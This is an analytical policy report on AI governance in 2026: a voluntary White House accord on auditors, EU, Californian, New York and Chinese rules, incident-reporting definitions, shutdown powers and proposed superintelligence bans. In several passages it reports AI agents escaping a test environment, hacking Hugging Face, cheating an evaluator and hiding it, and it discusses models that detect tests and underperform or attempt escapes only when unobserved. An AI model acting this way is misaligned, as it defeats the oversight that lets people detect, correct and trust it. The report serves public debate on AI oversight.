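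The Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting, on 15 October. That gave it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to advise on how the government should handle the technology. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the Force also commissioned a risk report from the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology, a panel of outside experts. The report will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and dual-use applications (those with both peaceful and harmful uses); and the control of models and accountability for them, which is the topic closest to the problem that the Hugging Face breach exposed.

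### The deadlines

The accord set no dates, but on 3 December the Force and the six companies agreed on some. The accord remained "nonbinding", according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists what each company has now committed to do. SpaceX takes the place of xAI, which it absorbed in February 2026.

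| What each company has undertaken | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Publish a dated plan for its technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for these controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Aim to convene independent directors, as a board committee, to check compliance | 31 January 2027 |

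The dates make it easier to check the promises, such as whether a company has an auditor on 1 January. But each company has to hire its auditor a month before it needs any minimum standards, so the company and auditor may agree on the scope of an audit before anyone has written down what the controls should achieve. The standards are also internal, so each of the six companies can set a different minimum. The companies only "aim" to hold the board meeting, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

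### An imagined failed audit

Suppose one of the six companies hires an auditor in December to check the alarm that should go off when an agent leaves its test environment. In spring the auditor stages 20 escapes, and the alarm misses six of them. The company plans to release a new model two weeks later.

The company had an alarm, so it can say it has established internal controls. The accord does not specify how many escapes an alarm must detect. The company's own minimum standards might, but the company wrote those standards and can change them.

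The internal checking team should have found the fault before the auditor did. Perhaps it did, and managers overruled it. Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI's executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Members of such a team can push for a fix, but they work for the people who want to release the model.

The auditor reports the six missed escapes to the board committee. The accord does not require the auditor to tell the government or the public. If the company dislikes the result, it can dispute the method, agree on a narrower scope for the next audit, or choose a different auditor.

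The committee then has to ensure that the company repairs the alarm. A board can delay a release, and a determined committee might insist on a delay. But the committee could also let the release go ahead and accept a repair three months later without the company breaching the accord, which sets no time limit for repairs. Directors may also hesitate to defy a founder. At Meta, Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes, so he can replace directors who defy him.

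No one above the committee is required to act. If the Force heard about the missed escapes, it could call the company in, but the accord gives it no means to stop the release. The FTC or investors could act if the company had announced that its safeguards passed the audit, but they would have much weaker grounds if it had kept quiet.

### The dispute over external audit

Speed is the best argument for the accord. Zuckerberg and Huang got six rival companies to agree within about a week, while Congress remained at an impasse. Duball reports that Johnson said the recommendations of an earlier House task force on AI were "rendered obsolete" by technological change. A statute written now might become just as outdated. Companies can revise a promise faster than legislators can amend a law, but that also means they can weaken it faster.

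Supporters can add that developers understand their models better than any official does. This is a good reason to let developers design the controls, but a much weaker reason to let them decide what counts as passing, because they still want to release the systems they understand.

The accord may also prepare the way for legislation. Zuckerberg and Amodei both called it a start, and a law requiring auditors and board committees would cost less for companies that already have them. There is a precedent in California, which later made the central promise of Seoul, publishing a safety framework, a legal duty for the largest developers. Trump's adviser David Sacks seems to see less need for a next step, and Basu describes him as treating the accord as "mission accomplished".

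The objections mostly concern the auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that the accord does not define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Her example is a firm that helps to design a company's controls, tests them under a narrow brief and issues a favourable report that customers mistake for approval of the whole system. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, so stricter rules on who may audit would probably bring it business, but her point about the missing definitions holds because anyone can check it against the accord's text.

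She wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of commercial ties, published methods and an independent review of the auditors' own work. The start-up AIUC has already published a framework for AI safety audits, developed with several AI companies and more than 250 executives from large corporations. Desai also mentions a joint offering by AIUC and AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, which combines a standard examination of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents. Both organisations stand to gain if such audits become normal, but quarterly retesting is still sensible because a company may replace an audited model within months.

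Under the accord, the company chooses and pays its auditor, an apparent conflict of interest that also exists in financial audits. Investors can rely on financial audits partly because American law, tightened after the accounting scandals at Enron and other companies in the early 2000s, limits what else an auditor may sell to its client and requires a public board to inspect auditors. Executives who knowingly certify false accounts can go to prison. The accord copies the structure of a financial audit but has none of these safeguards. AI auditors also face a problem that accountants do not, because a model may recognise a test and behave better during it.

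Musk said that the executives had essentially agreed to "grading each other's homework". This is unfair to the external auditors, but it fits the regular meetings at which the companies are to develop their own standards. Eric Barbry, a French lawyer quoted by New Vision, asks who will punish a company that breaks the principles, and doubts that an audit can prevent incidents. But he thinks that companies cannot simply ignore a voluntary code while demands for regulation grow. Duball reports that Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, argues that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers can reduce the risks, because the public bears the consequences of the companies' unsafe decisions.

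## Legal duties on AI developers

A company owes a legal duty whether or not it has promised anything. The law must specify who owes the duty, what event or measurement triggers it, what that party must then do, who enforces it, and what the penalty is for breach. The White House accord has no enforcer or penalty. AI statutes have both, but their weak point tends to be the trigger. A duty to report accidents achieves little if hardly any accidents meet the legal definition, which is roughly what happened in California in July 2026.

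### Four sets of rules compared

The table covers the EU's AI Act as it applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. It also covers China's main rules, the 2023 Interim Measures on generative AI services.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | China's Interim Measures |
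|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Subject** | Companies that put a model with systemic risk on the EU market | Frontier developers, with most duties for those earning over $500 million a year | Frontier developers earning over $500 million a year | Companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China |
| **Trigger** | Over 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute, or designation by the Commission | Over 10²⁶ FLOP | Over 10²⁶ FLOP | Launch of a service that could sway public opinion, whatever its compute |
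| **Obligation** | Test the model, reduce its risks, secure it, report serious incidents | Publish and follow a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days | Similar, with incident reports within 72 hours | Pass a security assessment and register before launch |
| **Enforcer** | The European Commission, through its AI Office | The state attorney general | The state attorney general | The Cyberspace Administration of China |
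| **Penalty** | Up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for repeat violations | Warnings, suspension of the service, fines under other laws |
| **In force** | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | Since August 2023 |

The EU postponed part of its AI Act. In May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed to move the duties on high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, to December 2027, and those on AI inside regulated products to August 2028. The dates for the rules on models with systemic risk did not change. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents, test a model itself or through experts it appoints, require changes and impose fines. A developer with a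 worldwide turnover of €10 billion can be fined up to €300 million. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

These duties apply to models on the EU market, so OpenAI could argue that they did not cover the unreleased prototype whose agents broke into Hugging Face. That argument is weaker for GPT‑5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released and which took part in the same attack. The AI Office will have to consider both models in its investigation.

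California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, and METR notes that they are then legally bound by it. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The Seoul promise to hold back a dangerous model becomes enforceable if a company copies it into its framework. A company can later weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. According to AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*, developers must also, every three months, send the state's Office of Emergency Services an assessment of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, and they must not lie about those risks or how they manage them.

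*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes the reasoning behind this. Companies have most of the expertise, so the law trusts them to design the precautions, and public bodies check their claims. The phrase "trust but verify" comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), the expert study that legislators used as the basis for SB 53. So far California has relied more on trust than on verification, because SB 53 does not require outside audits. New York and Illinois have nevertheless copied much of the law.

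In China, a company must pass a security assessment and register its model with the authorities before the public can use it, so officials can stop a launch by withholding registration. But the assessment mostly covers what the model says. The technical standard behind it lists 31 risks, beginning with content that violates "core socialist values", and requires at least 90 per cent of a sample of answers to pass. A government framework from September 2025 discusses loss of control but is not binding. The Interim Measures also exempt research and internal use, so a Chinese laboratory whose agents escaped during a test would not have broken these rules, though it might have broken hacking laws.

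### Placing a model against the thresholds

The rule of thumb for training compute, 6 × parameters × training tokens, comes from counting operations. A model performs about two operations per parameter to process one token, a multiplication and an addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter.

Take a model with 400 billion parameters that its developer trains on 15 trillion tokens:

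6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This is well over the EU's threshold and a little more than a third of California's. The developer would have to notify the European Commission within two weeks, but would have no duties under California's law for this model. To reach California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, the developer would have to train a model with about 1.1 trillion parameters on the same text, or train the 400-billion-parameter model on about 42 trillion tokens.

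A company can calculate in advance how much computation it will use to train a model, so small firms know that the law does not apply to them. The weakness of this measure is that developers keep finding ways to train more capable models with less computation.

### A capable model below the thresholds

DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters, and DeepSeek's technical report gives its training text as 14.8 trillion tokens. Putting both figures into the formula gives about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, comfortably above the EU's threshold. But V3 is a "mixture of experts", a design in which only some of the parameters work on any one token, in this case 37 billion. The correct sum is therefore:

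6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the Californian one. DeepSeek built R1-0528, the model that the American center jailbroke so easily in its tests, on V3. The EU's presumption would cover R1-0528 only if further training had tripled the total.

The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, but its developer can try to show that it does not. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if its abilities or reach are comparable to those of models above it. Designation requires officials to notice the model and make the case, and the AI Office has few staff to spare. From 2027, California's Department of Technology is to recommend yearly updates to the definitions in the state's frontier AI law, but only the legislature can change them.

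Governor Gavin Newsom made a version of this argument when he vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and stricter bill, in September 2024. He objected that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. The change is easier to defend because SB 53 requires much less of the companies it covers, and a crude threshold does less damage when it determines only who must publish documents and report incidents.

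### When an accident counts as an incident

Even a developer far above the threshold may not have to report a security incident. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) concludes that OpenAI arguably did not have to tell any state about the Hugging Face breach. The laws of California, New York and Illinois share one definition of a "critical safety incident", with four categories, three of which require actual harm. According to a California State Assembly analysis, even the theft of a model's weights counts only if someone dies or is hurt as a result.

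The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to evade controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it, and must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena doubted in July that anyone could show all of this. Part of it has since become easier to show, because the UN's scientific panel reported that the agents cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. The increase in catastrophic risk is still hard to demonstrate from a breach in which nobody was hurt. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* cites Politico's conclusion that the breach fell outside California's rules altogether.

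More generally, Arnold and Llerena criticize the definition as circular. Reports are meant to help officials find out whether a model deceived its developer and how dangerous that was, but the developer has to report only if it already knows. The report needs to contain little more than the date and a short summary.

California has since sued OpenAI, citing laws much older than SB 53. Attorney General Rob Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November 2026, cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. It alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs, in the weeks before the attack, that its agents had escaped and were misusing other people's systems. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to order changes in OpenAI's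 practices and make it give up any profits from the conduct he calls risky. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. General laws like these can cover accidents that nobody foresaw when writing them, but a court must first decide whether an AI developer's testing practices can be a public nuisance at all.

### What Newsom's order speeds up

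On 18 September 2026 California Governor Newsom, a likely presidential contender, signed *Executive Order N-9-26* (Governor of California, 2026), which brings forward the deadlines of two laws he had signed earlier that month. Neither is a shutdown law, though many people thought the order introduced a "kill switch" for AI. Colvin (2026), in *Potential Democratic candidates race to respond to AI threat amid Trump's dismissals*, described it as accelerating a California law that calls for independent oversight and kill switches.

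SB 813, the law on independent oversight, instructs the state's Government Operations Agency to set criteria for "independent verification organizations", outside bodies with proven expertise in assessing the risks of AI. The text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gave the agency until 1 January 2028, but Newsom's order brings that deadline forward to 1 May 2027. An organisation must show technical competence, manage its conflicts of interest and not be controlled by the company it assesses. It may take money from that company, but not on terms that depend on the result. It must report its methods and funding to the agency and the legislature every year.

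All of these obligations fall on the agency and the assessors. Under SB 813, no developer has to hire an assessor to build or release a model, and the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law, calls the framework voluntary. Developers have one incentive to take part. If someone sues a company over harm from its AI, a court may treat an audit under a recognised standard as relevant but not conclusive evidence. *Governor Newsom issues executive order to accelerate independent oversight* (Governor of California, 2026) describes the companion law, AB 1405, as a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence and integrity. AB 1405's new deadline is 1 December 2027.

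SB 813 would define who is fit to audit, which is part of what the White House accord lacks. The accord's signatories, however, have agreed to engage their auditors by 31 December 2026, four months before California has to publish its criteria.

Newsom's order only asks the agency to recommend, by 16 November, whether the law should require a kill switch. It also asks whether auditors should work inside the laboratories and whether the definition of a critical safety incident should cover cases like the July breach. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, notes that the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024 included a kill switch.

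The advice, when it came, went further than the questions. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises it:

- The state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment.
- Companies would need verified procedures for shutting down their models, and officials could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.
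- The state could cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement.

According to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), developers would also have to report critical incidents within 48 hours, down from 15 days, and disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. None of this is law. Legislators can propose bills once they return on 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown authority.

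### The federal government

No federal statute requires a developer to report a dangerous incident, but for about 15 months an executive order imposed a similar duty. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president make demands on industry for national security. Developers had to tell the Commerce Department when they were training a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, how they were protecting its weights and what their safety tests had found. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as a protein-design model, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10²³ FLOP. This was the only rule described here whose compute threshold depended on a model's training data. It was also the easiest to abolish, because a president could revoke it without a vote in Congress. President Trump did so on 20 January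 2025, his first day back in office.

Trump's allies then tried to remove the state laws as well. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI rules, but the Senate removed the moratorium on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. In December 2025 Trump signed an order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold federal broadband money from some states. The order cannot itself override a state law, which would take an act of Congress or a court ruling.

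The main bill on frontier AI would do the overriding in exchange for federal duties. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary from the Canary Institute, which is preparing comments for the sponsors, explains its three tiers:

- Any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP has to publish transparency reports, and to report critical incidents within 72 hours. There is no minimum revenue, so a rich start-up with nothing to sell is covered.
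- Developers with at least $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years also have to register, publish a safety framework and undergo an annual independent audit.
- The largest, probably about five companies, must in addition retain a licensed verification organisation that assesses them continuously.

Loss of control would count as a critical incident even if it harmed nobody, so the bill would probably have covered the Hugging Face breach. The commentary lists other gaps. The bill gives officials no power to subpoena documents, provides no money for the new office that would run the system, and omits the whistleblower protections in an earlier draft. It also lets officials raise the compute threshold but not lower it, although they would need to lower it if models keep gaining ability from less compute.

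In return, states could no longer enforce their own rules on transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting by frontier developers. This would displace SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law. According to the commentary, nothing links this override to the federal duties. If a court struck down the duties, for instance because they force companies to speak, the override would survive, and neither federal nor state rules would cover these matters. Adding one sentence to the bill would prevent that. If Congress does not pass the bill before the current session ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

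Anthropic has been circulating its own bill, which Politico published on 16 October 2026. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, in The Next Web, reports that safety advocates found it weaker than the main bill. It would not require evaluators to have a licence, and it too would override some state laws. Anthropic said the wording on this point was "not precise enough" and would be rewritten.

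### Who may block a model

These rules differ most in who can stop a model, and what that person must prove.

| Rules | Who may block a model | What they must show | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The European Commission, within the EU market | A breach of the rules, or a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk after an evaluation | In force |
| China's Interim Measures | The Cyberspace Administration | Nothing before launch, because the company has to pass the assessment | In force |
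| SB 53 | Nobody | Not applicable, since the attorney general can only seek fines | In force |
| California's recommendations | State officials | An emergency in which the company refuses to contain its system | Proposed |
| FRONTIER Act | The Secretary of Commerce | A written finding of imminent catastrophic risk | Bill |
| Anthropic's draft | A court, at the government's request | Imminent catastrophic risk | Draft |

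Under the FRONTIER Act, a minister would issue a blocking order first and defend it afterwards. The order could cover development and internal use as well as release, and would last 45 days provisionally and 90 days once final. The company would get an expedited hearing where the government had to prove its case, and defying the order could cost $10 million a day. Under Anthropic's draft, the government would have to convince a judge before it could issue an order. This protects a company from a president who wants to punish it, a reasonable worry when the White House already decides informally who gets the newest models. But going to court takes time, and escaped agents may need only a weekend to cause harm.

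The standard of proof matters more than who applies it. The FRONTIER Act defines catastrophic risk as at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from one incident. The July breach did far less harm than that, and an official would have struggled to show that such harm was imminent. The bill would therefore have required a report on the breach within 72 hours, but the breach probably would not have been grounds for anyone to halt the prototype. The European standard, a substantiated concern, is easier to meet, but it applies only to the EU market. A company can withdraw a model from Europe and keep running it in San Francisco.

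A shutdown order doesn't work on a model whose weights are already public. China's pre-launch checks avoid this problem for the services they cover, but they also give a government that censors its citizens a veto over what those citizens may use.

### Burden, secrecy and capture

Opponents of these laws say that writing reports takes engineers away from fixing the problem, and that fifty states could write fifty sets of rules. So far the rules vary little, since the three states with frontier laws define an incident the same way and differ mainly on deadlines. To reduce the burden on engineers, Arnold and Llerena suggest that companies file a brief notice at first and a full account once they have dealt with the emergency. They also want rules that don't penalize companies for being thorough. A company that has to disclose only what its own risk assessments find has a reason to assess less,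 unless someone sets a minimum standard for those assessments.

Reporting can also distort how models behave. *Congress moves at tech pace* observes that a developer under pressure to report fewer escapes can train its models not to attempt them, or end up with models that attempt them only when nobody is watching. Both would look like progress to a regulator who counts reports. This is a good reason to add independent testing rather than abandon reporting.

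Companies are justified in keeping some information secret, because a detailed account of how a model got past its safeguards would also help an attacker. SB 53, in the text published by CounselStack, allows only officials with a specific need to know to read the reports on internal use. Arnold and Llerena think some states keep too much secret, since a finding that stays inside a state agency protects nobody. Under SB 813, an assessor may redact trade secrets and security details but must describe and justify each redaction and keep the original for five years.

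Bonta's lawsuit suggests that oversight of AI developers depends heavily on powers to compel disclosure and the will to use them. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the lawsuit's allegation that OpenAI answered subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says it has published detailed technical and independent reports. If a state with subpoena power has had this much difficulty, the FRONTIER Act's new office, which would have no such power, could expect to learn mainly what developers chose to tell it.

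Capture, in which an industry comes to control its regulators, is the most awkward of the three objections because both sides use it. Critics of regulation suspect large companies of wanting rules that only they can afford. OpenAI once fought SB 53 and now wants a stronger version that, according to Fortune (2026), should go beyond reporting. The revenue thresholds address much of this suspicion, since a start-up with revenue below $500 million is exempt from most of OpenAI's duties. The objection would be stronger against the November proposal for standards that bind every AI company.

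Supporters of regulation worry about influence over the regulators. Few people understand frontier models, and they move between government, research institutes and the companies. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar co-led *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, contributed to *Trust but Verify*, and is now Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. In that role he welcomed parts of the November recommendations. Another contributor to *Trust but Verify* has joined OpenAI, and a third now works for the California office that receives the incident reports. None of this is improper, and a regulator that refused to hire such people would understand less about the technology. AI companies also apply cruder pressure through campaign spending. Colvin reports that they spent millions to defeat Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had championed an AI safety bill, when he ran for Congress in 2026, and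 he lost his primary.

Auditors face the same problem on a smaller scale. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that they are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories so that the laboratories will keep working with them. The November recommendations include licensing auditors and having state officials assign them to companies. An auditor would then have less reason to fear losing a client over a critical report, but might feel pressure to please the state instead.

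## Proposed bans on superintelligence

No law now in force limits how capable an AI model may become, so a developer that meets its duties to test, report and publish may then build a stronger model. A growing number of scientists and politicians want governments to ban superintelligence before anyone builds it.

People use "ban" for several kinds of proposal. A ban in the strict sense has no end date, so only a new law can lift it. A pause ends after a fixed time, or after some event such as the opening of a regulator, whether or not the technology has become safer. A licence system forbids anyone to act without permission, on the assumption that some applicants already qualify. A conditional ban lasts until someone shows that the technology is safe. It can be worded just like a licence system, but nobody can yet meet the condition, and perhaps nobody ever will.

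Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, has suggested wording for a conditional ban. Marcus (2026) quotes it with approval in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Under this wording, companies could continue to develop narrow tools. They could build systems with more combined intelligence, generality and autonomy only if they first "demonstrate with high assurance to a capable independent authority" that they can control those systems.

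### The calls of 2023 and 2025

The Future of Life Institute published an open letter in March 2023 asking AI laboratories to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, and asking governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, reports that more than 1,000 industry leaders and scientists signed the letter, including Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Elon Musk. No laboratory paused, and Musk launched xAI a few months later.

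In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which Maria Ressa announced at the UN General Assembly. They included Bengio, his fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the economist Joseph Stiglitz and Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI. They asked governments to reach an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026, with robust enforcement. The signatories left the choice of lines to governments but gave examples, including AI control of nuclear weapons and systems that copy themselves without permission. A government could therefore accept the call without wanting to ban superintelligence. The deadline is less than four weeks away, and governments have made no such agreement.

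The Future of Life Institute followed with the Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. It asks for a ban on developing superintelligence that would last until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. Under the second condition, even a demonstrably safe superintelligence would stay illegal if the public did not want it. The statement does not specify who would decide when either condition is met. Its signatories include Hinton, Bengio, Russell, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry, President Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice and President Trump's former chief strategist Steve Bannon.

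Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, first tried to slow AI development by pausing the construction of new data centres. A bill he introduced in the U.S. Senate on 25 March 2026 would stop construction until Congress passes a law to protect the public from the dangers of AI. Six months later, he proposed a ban on superintelligence.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the bill on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. Their announcement referred to the attack on Hugging Face, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The bill combines a permanent ban, a pause and a licence system.

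The permanent ban covers building or deploying superintelligence. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) explains that a system counts if it beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or if it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The sponsors' earlier summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar), set a lower threshold, including systems that only match people across a broad range of tasks. Both versions leave room for argument over whose performance counts, since it is much easier to beat an average adult at most tasks than to beat the best specialist at each. Senator Josh Hawley's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* also defines artificial superintelligence, but his bill is about evaluating AI, so a vague definition would do less damage there than in a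 criminal law.

The bill also forbids systems that might be on the way to superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) reports that it names six "precursor" characteristics and bans developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any one of them. The first is "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Another is the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also lists a system's capacity to deceive humans, modify its own functions, or give "uplift" to the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Deployment inside the developer's own company also counts, so this rule would have applied to OpenAI's unreleased prototype, which the EU's rules may not cover.

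The pause would apply to systems trained with 10²⁵ FLOP or more, the same threshold the EU uses. It would start immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules. A president who disliked the department could leave its posts empty, which usually weakens regulation but here would prolong the pause.

After the pause, only companies with a charter from the department could develop or sell advanced AI. A company would have to submit its plans before developing a system and get final approval before releasing it to the public. The department would also work with the State Department on international agreements to ban superintelligence.

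Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that violations could bring up to 20 years in prison in some cases. The criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones, according to *Reason*. In criminal law, recklessness usually means knowingly taking an unjustified risk. A manager who released a model despite suspecting that it could hack into computers might be guilty, even without wanting anyone to use it that way.

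### Would it outlaw today's AI?

Reason, a libertarian magazine that generally opposes regulation, argues that the ban would cover systems already in use. Much of the evidence comes from the sponsors, who wrote in their press release that today's models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI". The events of 2026 allow a rough test of five of the traits.

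| Precursor trait | What current systems have done | Would the ban apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Automating or greatly accelerating AI research | METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because of AI's help | Probably |
| Getting around restrictions to hack into computers | OpenAI's agents left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face | Yes |
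| Deceiving humans | The same agents cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it | Yes |
| Giving uplift to weapons design | British testers got a recipe for an anthrax weapon out of a chatbot | Only if the recipe would help a real attacker |
| Modifying its own functions | Agents can rewrite the software around a model, but rarely the model's own parameters | Unclear |

Since one trait is enough, Reason seems to be right about frontier models. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and he spoke hopefully of medical breakthroughs. The bill would not pause a program that reads X-rays, which has none of these traits, but it would probably pause ChatGPT.

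The ban on possession would go further still. Hugging Face, the victim of the July attack, used the downloadable model GLM-5.2 to analyse it. If GLM-5.2 can hack or deceive people, Hugging Face could have broken this law by possessing the model.

Legislators could solve part of this problem by specifying a measured level instead of just "capacity". They could use the length of hacking task a model can complete without help, which Britain's AI Security Institute already estimates. But measuring that level would require tests, and a model may detect a test and deliberately underperform. Marcus, a cognitive scientist who told the US Senate in 2023 that the country needed an AI agency, calls the proposal naive about benchmarking and warns that authoritarians could exploit the rules.

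### The argument for a ban

The argument for a ban has four premises: superintelligence may come soon, nobody can yet ensure it would be safe, the harm could be irreversible, and governments can define and enforce a ban.

The evidence that superintelligence may come soon has grown since the 2025 statement. METR's estimate suggests that AI is already speeding up AI development, and the directors of Britain's institute reached a similar view in their November letter. However, METR measured progress only on well-specified tasks, and AI might take years to master the rest of research. Supporters of a ban can answer that a reasonable chance of superintelligence arriving soon is enough to justify one, and that forbidding something nobody can build does little harm. This is a good argument for banning superintelligence itself, but it doesn't work for the precursor traits, because banning those would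 immediately take useful products off the market.

Hardly anyone claims to know how to make superintelligence safe. The UN's scientific panel found no guarantee that even current agents will follow instructions. Sanders argues that if AI leaders acknowledge they are losing control, it is irresponsible to let them build more advanced systems. Aircraft engineers learned to make planes safe by building them, studying each crash and trying again. The best reply to these concerns is that AI developers could do the same, but trying again might not be possible after losing control of a superintelligence. Researchers can also learn a great deal from existing models. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that would stop dangerous advances in capability but preserve access to current,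 safe applications. The Sanders-Casar bill is worse for safety research because, read literally, it would forbid scientists to possess a deceptive model, which is the kind they need to study.

Sanders compares the possible harm to the Chernobyl nuclear disaster or a global pandemic. These comparisons are too weak for his argument, because humanity recovered from both. The stronger claim is that a system that plans better than people could stop people from ever switching it off. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer who endorsed the bill in a personal capacity, told the Associated Press that on the current path the "most likely outcome is an existential catastrophe for humanity".

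Marcus objects that the bill concentrates on hypothetical future risks and neglects current ones. Delay also does harm, since people will die of diseases that a superintelligence might have cured. Supporters can reply that narrow medical tools would still be legal and that humanity can build superintelligence later if it turns out to be safe. But the second reply supports only a conditional ban, because a permanent one would give up the benefits even after the danger had passed, unless Congress repealed it.

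Marcus therefore prefers Aguirre's wording, which gives companies a standard to meet and a reason to invest in meeting it. The case for leaving the decision to Congress is that companies with a great deal of money at stake would constantly pressure an independent authority. They pressure Congress too, but its members would have to vote in public.

The hardest part of a ban is enforcement, because one country's ban does not bind developers elsewhere. Marcus thinks a unilateral American ban would guarantee that the United States falls behind. President Trump similarly told the UN in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". The heads of some leading laboratories are open to a coordinated slowdown. According to Sanders's office, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries were also pausing. In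 February, Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow development if other countries did the same.

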